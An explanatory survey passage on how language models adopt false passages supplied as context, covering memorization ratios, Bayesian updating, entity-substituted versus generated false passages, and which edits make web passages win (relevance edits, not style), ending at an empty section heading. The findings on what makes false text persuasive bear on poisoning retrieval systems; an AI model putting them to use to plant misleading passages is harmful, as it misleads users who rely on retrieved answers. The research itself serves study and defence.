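# How coherence, persuasion and repetition lead language models to adopt false passages

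## Stored knowledge, supplied passages and how adoption is measured

A large language model picks up facts from its training text as it learns to predict how text continues. Asked in 2023 for the capital of the Kingdom of France, ChatGPT answered Paris. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, recorded that answer and then had ChatGPT write a short passage contradicting it. According to the passage, the capital is Néma (actually a town in Mauritania), the French government's official website lists it as the capital, and the royal palace is there. A model given this passage with the question can answer Paris, from its training, or Néma, from the passage. Researchers have found models doing either, and the same model's answer can change depending on how the passage is written, how many other passages agree with it and what the prompt asks for.

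A model's *stored knowledge* is what it answers when it is given no text to draw on. Papers usually call this parametric memory, because it comes from the weights, the numbers set during training. Stored knowledge can be false. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short factual questions drawn from Wikidata, ChatGPT answered 44.6% correctly and 44.4% wrongly, and declined the rest. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, it named Martin Ransohoff, but the producer was Otto Preminger. A passage that names Preminger is therefore correct even though it contradicts the model's stored knowledge.

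A *contradicting passage*, which backs an answer other than the stored one, is therefore not the same as a *false passage*, whose central claim is untrue. The Néma text is both. A *supporting passage* agrees with the stored answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *Adoption* means that the model gives the passage's claim as its own answer. Quoting the claim, attributing it to someone or rebutting it doesn't count.

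Models get supplied text mostly through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software fetches documents for a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers, to make up for what training missed. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that has stored Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, while a retrieved text names Matt Garman as chief executive from June 2024. Here the model should follow the text. The same tendency to accept corrections also lets false passages through, but always keeping the stored answer would not be a solution, because the model would then reject correct updates too.

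When a model is given a single passage, the text can conflict only with the model's own stored answer. But retrieval often returns several passages, which may contradict each other. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. The model then has to weigh the passages against each other, and it may favor whichever one agrees with its stored knowledge (the confirmation bias discussed in a later section). Results from tests with a single passage therefore don't carry over to tests with conflicting passages, or the reverse.

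### The standard experiment

In the basic design, the researcher asks a model a question without a passage, records the answer, then supplies a passage that contradicts that answer and asks again. Most of the work goes into making sure that the two answers can be meaningfully compared.

Xie and colleagues asked each model for an answer and for background to support it, and threw out the questions it declined to answer. They then repeated each remaining question with the model's own background text as the only passage. If the answer changed, the stored knowledge wasn't firm, so they dropped that question too. ChatGPT changed its answer on 4.7% of the PopQA questions here, and Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model, on 16.6%.

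For the remaining questions, the researchers picked a rival answer of the same type (a city for a city, a composer for a composer) and told ChatGPT to write a short, realistic piece of evidence for it, inventing details as needed. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. Of 14,267 questions, just under 8,000 remained for ChatGPT. The researchers then supplied the contradicting passage and asked again, offering three options: the stored answer, the passage's answer and "Uncertain".

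Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated an older experiment on 31 openly available models with inputs as simple as "The capital of Poland is London", followed immediately by the question. Their results also show why it matters to first ask the question without the false sentence. The older GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the book authors they were asked about, even when nothing contradicted them. They had no stored answer to give up, so the fact that they almost never gave one after reading a contradicting sentence is not evidence of deference. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a study of conflicts involving images as well as text, avoids this problem by keeping only the facts that a model recalls correctly when nothing contradicts them.

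The usual summary figure is the *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = stored answers ÷ (stored answers + passage answers)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with a passage that contradicts its stored answer. It gives the stored answer 30 times, gives the passage's answer 60 times and replies "uncertain" 10 times. The ratio excludes the uncertain replies, so it is 30/90, or 33%. A higher ratio means more reliance on stored knowledge.

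The *flip rate* is the share of all questions on which the supplied text reverses the model's original answer. In the same example it is 60/100, or 60%. One minus the memorization ratio would give 67%, and the difference comes entirely from the uncertain replies. Neither measure shows whether a change improved the answer. Changing Ransohoff to Preminger and changing Paris to Néma both count as flips.

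Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint by an independent researcher, reports something close to a flip rate for recent models. He asked five models 450 PopQA questions, kept each model's answer in the conversation, and then added a one-sentence contradicting claim with the remark that a new source disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the claim on 85.1% of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 84.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 96.0%. These rates include many questions the models had first answered wrong; Claude's unaided accuracy was 52%. In the third of the questions with the best-known subjects, where stored knowledge should be firmer, Claude and GPT-5.5 still switched about 71% of the time.

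### What a fair reader would do

Whether 71% is too high depends on how much a reader ought to move. Bayes' rule supplies a standard. Write the reader's initial belief in the claim as odds, so that a belief of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Then multiply by a likelihood ratio for each independent passage:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of passage 1 × likelihood ratio of passage 2 × …

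The likelihood ratio is the probability of encountering such a passage if the claim is true, divided by the probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 means that such passages appear three times as often for true claims as for false ones. The calculations below start from a 10% probability that the claim is true.

| What the reader has seen | Odds for the claim | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
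| No passage | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One passage for it | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two independent passages for it | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three independent passages for it | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Three copies of one passage | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| One passage for it, one equally strong against | 1 to 9 | 10% |

In the last row, the opposing passage has a ratio of 1/3. Since 3 × 1/3 = 1, the reader's belief returns to its starting level.

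The row with the copies follows from the exact form of the rule, in which each new ratio takes account of everything the reader has already seen. A website that copies everything will copy the first passage whether the claim is true or false, so the copy has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. Many real cases fall between copying and independence. If two newspapers run the same agency story, one of them after checking it by phone, the ratio might be 3 for the first and perhaps 1.5 for the second, which would bring the reader to 33%.

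This overlap is hard to track in practice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that uses a language model to estimate the likelihoods and ordinary arithmetic to update its forecasts. An exact update would need the full history of the evidence or an adequate summary of it, and by the paper's own account, the method guarantees neither.

The passage alone does not determine the likelihood ratio. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) states formally that a bare statement has a correct Bayesian response only given a model of its source. If a source asserts a claim like this one 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3. If a hoaxer would have written the passage whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1, however well the passage reads.

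To test a language model against this standard, researchers need a number to represent its belief. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing whether models bend toward their users' opinions, uses "belief" to mean only the probability that a model states when asked. Studies using broadly similar measures have found mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared expected with observed updates in five model families and found that larger and more capable models came closer to Bayes' rule. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that models gained confidence from true evidence much as the rule requires, but departed from it with other types of evidence.

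Recent models also differ considerably in how much evidence shifts their beliefs. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds up each model's updates, excluding its starting belief, in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a likelihood ratio of 3 is about 4.8. After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 (in its non-thinking mode) had moved 4.37 decibels toward the truth on average and Claude Opus 5 only 1.39. Shifts of that size would raise a belief held at 10% to about 23% and 13%, respectively.

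A reader who gives the claim a 25% chance of being true still thinks it is probably false, and if asked for a single answer should give the stored one. With only two answers in contention, a fair reader who starts at 10% switches to the passage's answer only when the combined ratio passes 9, and one who starts at 1% switches only when it passes 99.

Jeripity Venkata also tested a condition in which the model saw the one-sentence claim and the question, but not its own earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the claim's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, and the rates were hardly lower for the best-known subjects. The claims came with no source or argument, so it is hard to see how one could have a ratio of 99, or even 9. Either these models are extremely credulous, or they sometimes give the claim's answer without judging the claim to be true.

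### Forced choices

The answer format is part of the problem. A person who read the Néma passage might reply that the text gives Néma but that the capital was Paris. A multiple-choice question doesn't allow that reply, because the model must pick one option and the false answer is among them.

An "uncertain" option helps, but the memorization ratio excludes "uncertain" answers, so similar ratios can result from different behavior. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its stored answer and one opposing it, the ratio was 43% on PopQA and 50% on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. ChatGPT chose "uncertain" on 0.6% of the PopQA questions and 33.7% of the StrategyQA ones. Its StrategyQA responses were therefore split about evenly between the stored answer, the opposing passage's answer and "uncertain".

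Scoring can force a choice between two answers even when the prompt doesn't. One method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the stored answer and the passage's answer, and counts the more probable one. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this method against models' free continuations. The two methods' measurements of how often models gave the stored answer had a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was lower for the passage's answer, at about 0.73, mainly because free continuations sometimes gave a third answer, which the first method can't count.

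Free answers have to be graded, and the grader can introduce errors. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tried GPT-4o as the grader and found that it marked down replies that matched the reference answer but conflicted with its own stored knowledge. On a sample of 50 replies, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The researchers went back to multiple choice, but had the model being tested write an explanation before choosing.

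The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. After the same sentence about Poland and London, Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer 0.0% of the time when the text continued as a question and answer, and 95.0% of the time when it continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Fouilhé and colleagues fed the models raw text without chat formatting, so neither number can be used to predict how the same model behaves as an assistant. The gap is still a good reason to distrust any single percentage offered as a measure of a model's resistance to false text.

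### Adoption or obedience

In many experiments and real retrieval systems, the model is told to answer from the text, so a model that answers "Néma" is following instructions. In the terms of *Same Answer, Different Future*, an instruction to assume a statement is a limiting case in which no amount of contrary evidence should change the answer. Adoption under such an instruction does not show how the model weighs evidence.

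Changing the instruction while keeping the passage the same shows how much of adoption comes from following instructions. Jeripity Venkata did this with 100 of his questions. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave its false answer every time. When the models were instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%. The two open-weight models were less compliant. Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. So the first three models' near-total adoption under a plain prompt came largely from a default assumption about what the user wanted.

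*Task Matters* is the more thorough test, and its results are less reassuring. Sun and colleagues started with questions that had at least two defensible answers, each backed by a real passage. They asked each model whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. The passage for the rejected answer served as the plausible contradiction, and GPT-4o wrote an implausible one. For example, if a model accepts that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars and the implausible one to a dance party. Sun and colleagues then used each passage in several tasks: copying out the relevant sentence, answering only from the text, answering only from stored knowledge, or combining the two.

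In the stored-knowledge task, the prompt told the model to "ignore everything given to you". GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model added in a later revision of the paper, scored 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradicting passage and 33.7% with a plausible one. Obedience can't explain the drop, because the instruction was to disregard the passage. In a separate test of Mistral-7B, a small open model, firmer wording helped only a little. Its accuracy against plausible contradictions was 18.5% when the prompt asked it to try to use its own knowledge and 23.1% when the prompt said it must.

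Stored knowledge also interfered when models were told to answer strictly from the text. Every model did worse when the text contradicted its stored answer than when the two agreed. For GPT-5.2, the gap was about 31 points with implausible passages. Only the copying task, which needs hardly any knowledge, was largely unaffected.

GPT-5.5 nearly always resisted a false sentence when told to, while GPT-5.2 lost 55 points when given passages it was told to ignore. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence, a warning about errors and questions with a single settled answer. Sun and colleagues used real prose, no warning and questions on which informed sources disagree, where a model's stored answer may well be less firm. The kind of passage is a likely cause, since models adopt coherent passages more often than crudely edited ones.

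Adoption rates should therefore be reported with the instructions the model received. When Xie and colleagues gave a model only contradicting text, they told it to answer according to the given information "and your knowledge". They left those three words out when they supplied passages on both sides. Their adoption rates for a lone passage come from a prompt that expressly allowed the stored answer, so the instructions differ slightly between these results and the mixed-passage results, as well as the evidence.

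## Coherent passages and edited passages

The quickest way to make a false passage is to swap a single name in a true one. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this method, which researchers now call *entity substitution*, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software picked out questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, chose a different answer, and put it wherever the original appeared in the passage. In one example, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a text on the First World War, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. A model that was given this text and asked whom the United States had fought still answered Germany.

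Their main model was T5, a text generator that they first trained to answer questions with a retrieved passage at hand. They counted only the questions it had answered correctly from the unedited passage, so that a changed answer had to come from the edit. After training on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, T5 rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The remaining answers matched neither. After reading that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model replied "the oiled bird". (It means "the crazy chicken".)

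The memorization ratio also rose with model size. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, it went from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

The way Longpre and colleagues trained T5 accounts for much of the effect in results like these, which suggested that models hold on to what they have stored and that larger models do so more. In one comparison, the ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also occurred in the training data and 1.5% on questions whose answers did not. The ratio was also higher when the training passages were a poor match for the questions, presumably because T5 then learned that passages often lack the answer. Adding edited passages to the training data reduced the 27.1% to 1.9%. A chat assistant has a very different training history, so there is no reason to expect the same ratios from it.

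When an edit replaced an answer with another of the same type, human judges found the new answer grammatical in 84% of passages, compared with 98% for the original answers. Judges accepted only 16% of edits designed to produce nonsense, such as a passage in which the United Nations, instead of Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven. Even in 2021, the model T5 sometimes gave the original answer when the replacement didn't fit its surroundings. On questions close to its training data, it did so at least 83% of the time when a name had replaced a date or number. It gave the nonsensical replacement more often when the original answer was itself a name.

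### Writing the passage from scratch

Xie and colleagues blamed the editing. If one name changes and the rest of the text still describes the original, a model can easily spot the mismatch and fall back on its stored answer. They therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages. On PopQA, with ChatGPT also as the model under test, the procedure went like this:

1. Ask each of the 14,267 questions, requesting the answer in one paragraph and the reasons in the next. The reasons become the background text. ChatGPT gave a usable reply to 12,435 questions.
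2. Check that the background supports the answer, using a separate classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. This left 9,359 questions. On 200 examples that the researchers checked by hand, the classifier was 99% accurate.
3. Ask again with the background as the only passage, and drop the question if the answer changes. This left 8,920.
4. Choose a rival answer. If the stored answer is correct, take one that is correct for a similar question (another country's capital, say). If the stored answer is wrong, take the correct one. Turn it into a one-line claim, such as "Néma is the capital of Kingdom of France".
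5. Tell ChatGPT to write realistic evidence for the claim, inventing whatever it needs, and run the classifier again to confirm that the passage supports the claim. This left 7,949.

For StrategyQA, where every answer is true or false, they flipped the stored answer and had ChatGPT word the claim.

The last check cut Vicuna-33B's questions from 7,624 to 3,787. All this filtering limits the test to a model's firmest answers and to passages whose point is unmistakable, whereas ordinary retrieved text is often less clear.

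For comparison, Xie and colleagues also made edited passages by swapping names in the models' own background texts. The table shows their example of an edit next to a summary of one generated passage.

| | Edited passage | Generated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the capital of the United States? | Who composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*? |
| Stored answer | Washington, D.C. | Antonio Vivaldi |
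| Passage's answer | London | Yasunori Mitsuda |
| Text | "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." | Mitsuda, known for video-game soundtracks, explains in an interview that the director Davide Livermore asked him for the music. He studied Italian opera for months, and La Scala in Milan staged the premiere in 2019. |
| Clues to the stored answer | The Washington Monument | None beyond the opera's title |

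A reader might well doubt that a video-game composer wrote an Italian opera, but the generated passage includes a story to explain it. The edited passage only changes the Washington Monument's location to London, and ChatGPT answered "Washington, D.C." after reading it.

That was typical. Models that saw only an edited passage tended to keep their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. The larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models also kept them more often than the smaller ones did. With generated passages the result was close to the reverse. The clearest numbers come from a condition with two generated contradicting passages and no supporting passage:

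| Model | Memorization ratio, PopQA | Memorization ratio, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 32.1% |

The models also seemed confident when they adopted a passage's answer. In a sample of cases where Llama2-7B was given a single contradicting passage and chose the passage's answer, it usually assigned that answer a probability of at least 95%.

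The results on StrategyQA are less uniform. The two Vicuna models kept many of their stored answers, and PaLM2 replied "uncertain" 22.6% of the time. The ratio excludes these "uncertain" replies. With them included, PaLM2 gave the passage's answer in about 63% of its replies, not the 82% a reader might infer from the table.

In the Llama 2 rows, the 70-billion-weight model kept its stored answer more often than the 7-billion-weight one when the passage was an edit, but the two were nearly equal when the passage was generated. Xie and colleagues supposed that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent sentences. They didn't test this directly, but the results are consistent with it.

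They also read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its stored answer against a single generated passage. In 34 of them, the question or passage was at fault: the passage was ambiguous, the claim contradicted common sense, or the question gave away its own answer (one asked which sport was played at EuroBasket 1953). One passage meant to show that snow is black contained both that claim and an explanation that snow crystals reflect all colors equally and so look white. Generated text isn't always coherent, and some passages failed to change the model's answer because they were badly written.

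### What the comparison leaves open

The edited and generated passages in the main experiment differ in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't establish that coherence made the difference.

Leftover clues are the most obvious rival explanation. The London text reads oddly, but it also mentions a monument that a model associates strongly with the right answer. A researcher could separate the two explanations by moving the monument as well, or by removing it. Not every edit leaves such a clue, and the London example is probably close to the worst case. Replacing Paris with Néma in ChatGPT's own background text, for example, gives a false but coherent passage about a city that became the capital for its central location and has been a royal center since medieval times.

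The passages also differ in their details, which all support the new answer in a generated passage but were chosen to support the old one in an edited passage. In the edits, the new answer was a random name of the same type, whereas the generated passages used the correct answer whenever the model's stored answer was wrong. Before filtering, ChatGPT got nearly as many PopQA questions wrong as right, so some of its switches to the generated passages were probably corrections. A model that has weakly learned the right answer might adopt it more readily than a random name.

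Xie and colleagues ran three smaller tests on ChatGPT that separate some of these factors. All three also included a supporting passage, so they show what helps a contradicting passage compete with a supporting one, but not whether the model adopts a contradicting passage that appears alone.

They first sorted the PopQA and StrategyQA questions by the relative length of the two passages. ChatGPT tended to favor the longer passage, especially on StrategyQA, where longer passages generally contain more reasoning steps. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

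Next they cut one side down to its bare answer. On PopQA, ChatGPT gave the contradicting passage's answer 56.7% of the time when both passages were intact, but only 18.8% of the time when the contradicting passage was reduced to its bare answer. Reducing the supporting passage instead barely changed how often ChatGPT gave the stored answer, which went from 42.7% to 43.9%. A bare answer has nothing incoherent in it and no leftover clues, so the contradicting side needed some substance as well as coherence to win against a full supporting passage.

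The third test split a StrategyQA passage into its separate facts. In 38.2% of cases, ChatGPT switched from the side it had previously chosen to the other side, whose passage was still intact. The facts were the same, so presenting them as one connected text seems to have affected ChatGPT's choice. However, splitting a passage also changes the number and order of items in the prompt, and ChatGPT's answers on StrategyQA were sensitive to order.

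GPT-5.5 nearly always adopted Jeripity Venkata's single false sentences when nothing opposed them, even though they had no detail. A lack of supporting detail therefore probably doesn't explain why the edited passages failed. Incoherence and leftover clues are more likely reasons. This argument is loose, because it compares models three years apart under different prompts.

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 resisted implausible passages written by GPT-4o far more often than plausible ones from real sources. So a fluent passage can still fail to persuade a recent model because its claim is absurd. But the passages differed in authorship as well as plausibility, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coherence either.

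Whatever the cause, a model that rejects edited passages may still accept a false passage by a competent writer. Tests that use only entity substitution therefore probably overstate how well models resist false text.

### More models and other kinds of conflict

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the lone-passage test on a much larger scale. They altered 2.9 million claims from Wikidata and had Llama-3-70B write evidence for them in the style of a Wikipedia article, a book or a news report. They tested twelve open models from four families (Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5), asking each model only questions it already answered correctly. Unlike in PopQA, therefore, none of the altered passages corrected a model's wrong answer.

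All twelve models had memorization ratios below 50% when a contradicting passage was the only text, so they gave the passage's answer more often than their own. That is a looser bound than the PopQA numbers above, but some models were far below 50%, such as Qwen1.5-4B, which gave the passage's answer about 97.5% of the time. The benchmark has no edited passages for comparison, so its results confirm that models readily adopt generated passages but don't show that coherence is the reason.

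Su and colleagues separate three kinds of conflict. A *misinformation* passage changes a fact outright. A *temporal* passage places the changed fact in the future, for example with Elon Musk running Google in 2035. A *semantic* passage describes someone else with the same name, such as an Elon Musk who studied at Carnegie Mellon. The models kept their stored answers least often when given temporal and semantic passages. Su and colleagues infer that subtle conflicts, which seem reasonable and are close to what a model has stored, cause more confusion than plain errors do.

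A more mundane reading is that the models answered about the year or person in the passage. A passage about 2035 doesn't contradict anything about who runs Google today, and a namesake's education doesn't contradict the famous Musk's. If someone supplies a text about a different Elon Musk and asks where Elon Musk studied, "Carnegie Mellon" may be the right answer. In another of the researchers' experiments, with one supporting and one contradicting passage, Llama3-70B had a memorization ratio of 67.5%, which dropped to 8.3% when they added the year or a description of the person to the question. They take this as a sign that models rely more on specific, detailed text. But the added words also specify which year or person the question is about, and only the contradicting passage covers that year or person. Of the three kinds of passage, only the misinformation passages cleanly test whether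 a model adopts a falsehood.

In the benchmark, larger models of the same family had lower ratios when given one passage on each side. For Llama 2, the ratio fell by about 5 points from 7 to 13 billion weights and by another 6 from 13 to 70 billion. The trend was the opposite for T5, and for Llama 2 models reading edited passages. The finding that larger models rely more on memory therefore seems specific to edited text and to T5's training.

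Su and colleagues then trained three models further on text that contained conflicting claims. With one conflicting claim for every two originals, Mistral-7B gave the original answer 37.6% less often when it had no passage. A passage supporting the original answer restored its performance. Similar training barely changed how often Qwen1.5-4B adopted a lone contradicting passage, but the rate was already 97.5% and had little room to rise. It reached 98.4% after training.

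### Machine-written and human-written text

A language model wrote nearly all the persuasive passages discussed so far, and models may favor machine-written text. Such a preference can't explain the gap that Xie and colleagues found, because their edited passages also began as a model's own writing. But that preference would still matter a great deal for retrieval, where machine-written pages increasingly appear alongside human-written ones.

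Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave language models two passages of about 100 words with each question. One was the top Wikipedia result from a retrieval system, and the other was a background text that a language model had written from the question alone. They kept only the questions for which exactly one of the passages led to the correct answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% of the items correctly when only the generated passage was right, but 17.7% when only the retrieved passage was right. GPT-3.5 and two smaller Llama 2 models scored about as low on this second set.

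GPT-3.5 favored generated passages even when they contradicted its stored answers. Tan and colleagues tested this with questions on which the stored answer, the generated passage and the retrieved passage all disagreed. GPT-3.5 gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the retrieved passage's 12.9% and its own stored answer 0.9%. When Llama-2-13B wrote the generated passages instead of GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 still gave their answer 67.2% of the time and the retrieved passage's 15.3%.

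They found two likelier causes. One was that the generated passages tended to repeat the wording of the question, and the preference was stronger where they repeated much more of it than the retrieved passages did. The other was completeness. Retrieval systems usually cut articles into fixed-length blocks, so a retrieved passage may start or stop in the middle of a thought.

To test completeness, the researchers prepared the generated passages in three ways. In the first, the model wrote a complete text of about 100 words. In the other two, it wrote a longer text, which they cut to that length either at the end of a sentence or wherever the limit fell. They selected questions to which all three versions were about equally similar. Their score is (g − r)/(g + r), where g is the share of answers that match the generated passage and r is the share that match the retrieved passage. The table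 shows this score converted to g/(g + r), the generated passage's share of the answers that match either passage.

| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.6% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 74.3% | 79.0% | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| Cut at the word limit | 74.0% | 78.3% | 61.0% | 63.9% |

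Ending a passage mid-sentence made almost no difference, but the generated passage lost 13 to 18 points in three of the four columns, and only 3 in the other, when the rest of its text was missing. This is a much cleaner test than comparing edited with generated passages, because length and similarity to the question hardly vary. However, the model wrote the complete and cut versions separately, so they contain different material, and a text planned for 100 words probably fits more of its argument into them than a longer text cut to that length.

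A complete passage can also be inconsistent. One of the complete passages is about the German defense line of the First World War that the Allies called the Hindenburg Line. According to the passage, the Allies called it the Westwall during that war, and Germany built it between 1936 and 1940, though the war ended in 1918.

Later in 2024, Chen, Jin and colleagues reported roughly the opposite result in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B paraphrase human-written passages while keeping the facts, then gave the models two versions and asked which one they had used for the answer. When both passages were true or both were false, GPT-3.5 picked its own text over the human one 57% of the time on Natural Questions and 59% on MS MARCO, a set of search questions from Microsoft. Llama-2-70B did so 52% and 41% of the time.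 The order of the passages had a larger effect on GPT-3.5's choices, and it picked the first one more than 70% of the time.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A paraphrased encyclopedia paragraph still has the answer somewhere in the middle, while the generated passages in the earlier study were written to answer the question. Chen and colleagues also tried this on 100 passages, having the models write directly from a question and its answer. GPT-3.5 chose these passages 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. It therefore seems to favor text written for the question, which a human could write just as well. Llama-2-70B doesn't fit this explanation, since it chose them only 38% and 57% of the time. The earlier study found a strong preference in smaller Llama 2 models, and nobody has reconciled the two results in these papers.

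"Not biased" is also too strong when both passages are false, which is the case that matters most here. In that case, the models' preference for their own text rose to between 63% and 68% on Natural Questions, but stayed between 50% and 58% on MS MARCO.

More encouragingly, the models usually chose true passages over false ones. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 picked a true human passage over its own false one 70.3% of the time, and Llama-2-70B did so 81.4% of the time. They did so less often, but still in most cases, on questions they had got wrong five times out of five without a passage (58.6% for GPT-3.5 and 75.4% for Llama-2-70B). Chen and colleagues attribute this to patterns that the models learned in training.

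But they made their false passages by entity substitution again, replacing the right answer with a wrong one and leaving the rest of the text accurate. One of their passages is about *Bat Out of Hell*, a 1977 Meat Loaf album that *Rolling Stone* ranked in 2003 among the greatest of all time. With the release date changed to 2005, the magazine appears to have ranked the album two years before it came out. A model could reject that passage for the contradiction, even if it had never learned when the album was released.

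## Relevance, style, argument and claimed authority

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored passages written to answer the question, which suggests that models respond to *relevance*, or how closely a text addresses what the user asked. A false page can be as relevant as a true one, so relevance is a poor guide to truth. People also judge a web page by other features, such as whether it cites research or keeps a neutral tone. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) measured how much these features matter when a model chooses between two real web pages.

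### Relevance and style in rival web pages

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for each answer and took the top 20 results. Claude Instant and GPT-4 then judged which answer each page supported, and the researchers kept only the pages where the two models agreed. From each page they took the stretch of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) that best matched the question. They also dropped passages whose position the model under test misread, so the dataset, ConflictingQA, differs slightly from model to model. The version for Llama-2 Chat has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

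In each trial, the model saw one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", without web addresses or dates, and had to answer yes or no. A passage's *win rate* is the share of trials in which the model gave that passage's answer. For example, if a "yes" passage is paired with five "no" passages, each in both orders, and the model answers yes in seven of the ten trials, the passage's win rate is 70%. The prompt told the model to use only the text, so win rates measure how passages do against each other, not against the model's own knowledge.

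The researchers first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. The clearest was the passage's similarity to the question, as scored by a retrieval model. It correlated strongly with win rate in four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4, but its analysis had only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Sharing a longer run of words with the question also helped, though less. Ease of reading and breadth of vocabulary made no difference. Positive sentiment and predictable wording had small effects that varied by model.

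This correlation might arise because pages devoted to a question also tend to have better evidence on it. Wan and colleagues therefore edited the "yes" passages, mostly with Claude Instant, and measured how the win rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. The table lists the ten edits and, for each, the average length of the longest word sequence that the edited passage shared with the question.

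| Edit | Intended to change | Shared sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Open with a line stating that the text is about the question | Relevance | 6.89 |
| Rewrite to bear more closely on the question | Relevance | 5.08 |
| Add one sentence that makes the answer obvious | Relevance | 3.64 |
| Add sentences with keywords from the question | Relevance | 2.47 |
| Add information on the general topic | Style | 2.46 |
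| Add a fake author's name and phone number | Style | 2.41 |
| Add scientific references | Style | 2.38 |
| Rewrite to sound more confident | Style | 2.17 |
| Rewrite to sound more objective | Style | 2.15 |
| Rewrite in technical language | Style | 1.97 |

The relevance edits raised win rates substantially compared with the control, while the style edits tended to have no effect or to lower them. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people find important.

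The opening line is the best evidence for the first half of that conclusion. It only names the question, so it should have a likelihood ratio of 1, yet passages won more often with it. Two of the other relevance edits are harder to interpret. The added sentence asserts the answer, and Claude was instructed to emphasize the sentences that answer the question when it wrote the relevance rewrite. Both edits make a passage more relevant but also make its position clearer, and a model that has to answer yes or no may be choosing the clearer text.

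The second half has weaker support. The instructions for adding information called for six sentences that would not influence the answer either way, so a model was right to ignore those sentences. A language model added the scientific references under instructions not to change the content, so they probably added no real evidence. A model that can't look up a citation also has some reason to discount it. These edits show that superficial signs of good evidence didn't sway the models, but not how the models would have responded to better evidence.

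In ConflictingQA, some pages on opposite sides of a question don't contradict each other. On whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one page warns that erythritol may raise the risk of heart attacks, and another explains that the body can process xylitol without insulin. Both may be right, so a model that must answer yes or no has little basis for choosing between them except which page seems more relevant to the question.

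Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate the credibility of single passages from one to five, and the ratings had little relation to the win rates. They take this to mean that models can't put into words what convinces them. But they asked how credible the source was, and a credible source can be vague about the question, so even a careful human reader could rate a passage highly without being convinced by it.

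### Style in a lone false passage

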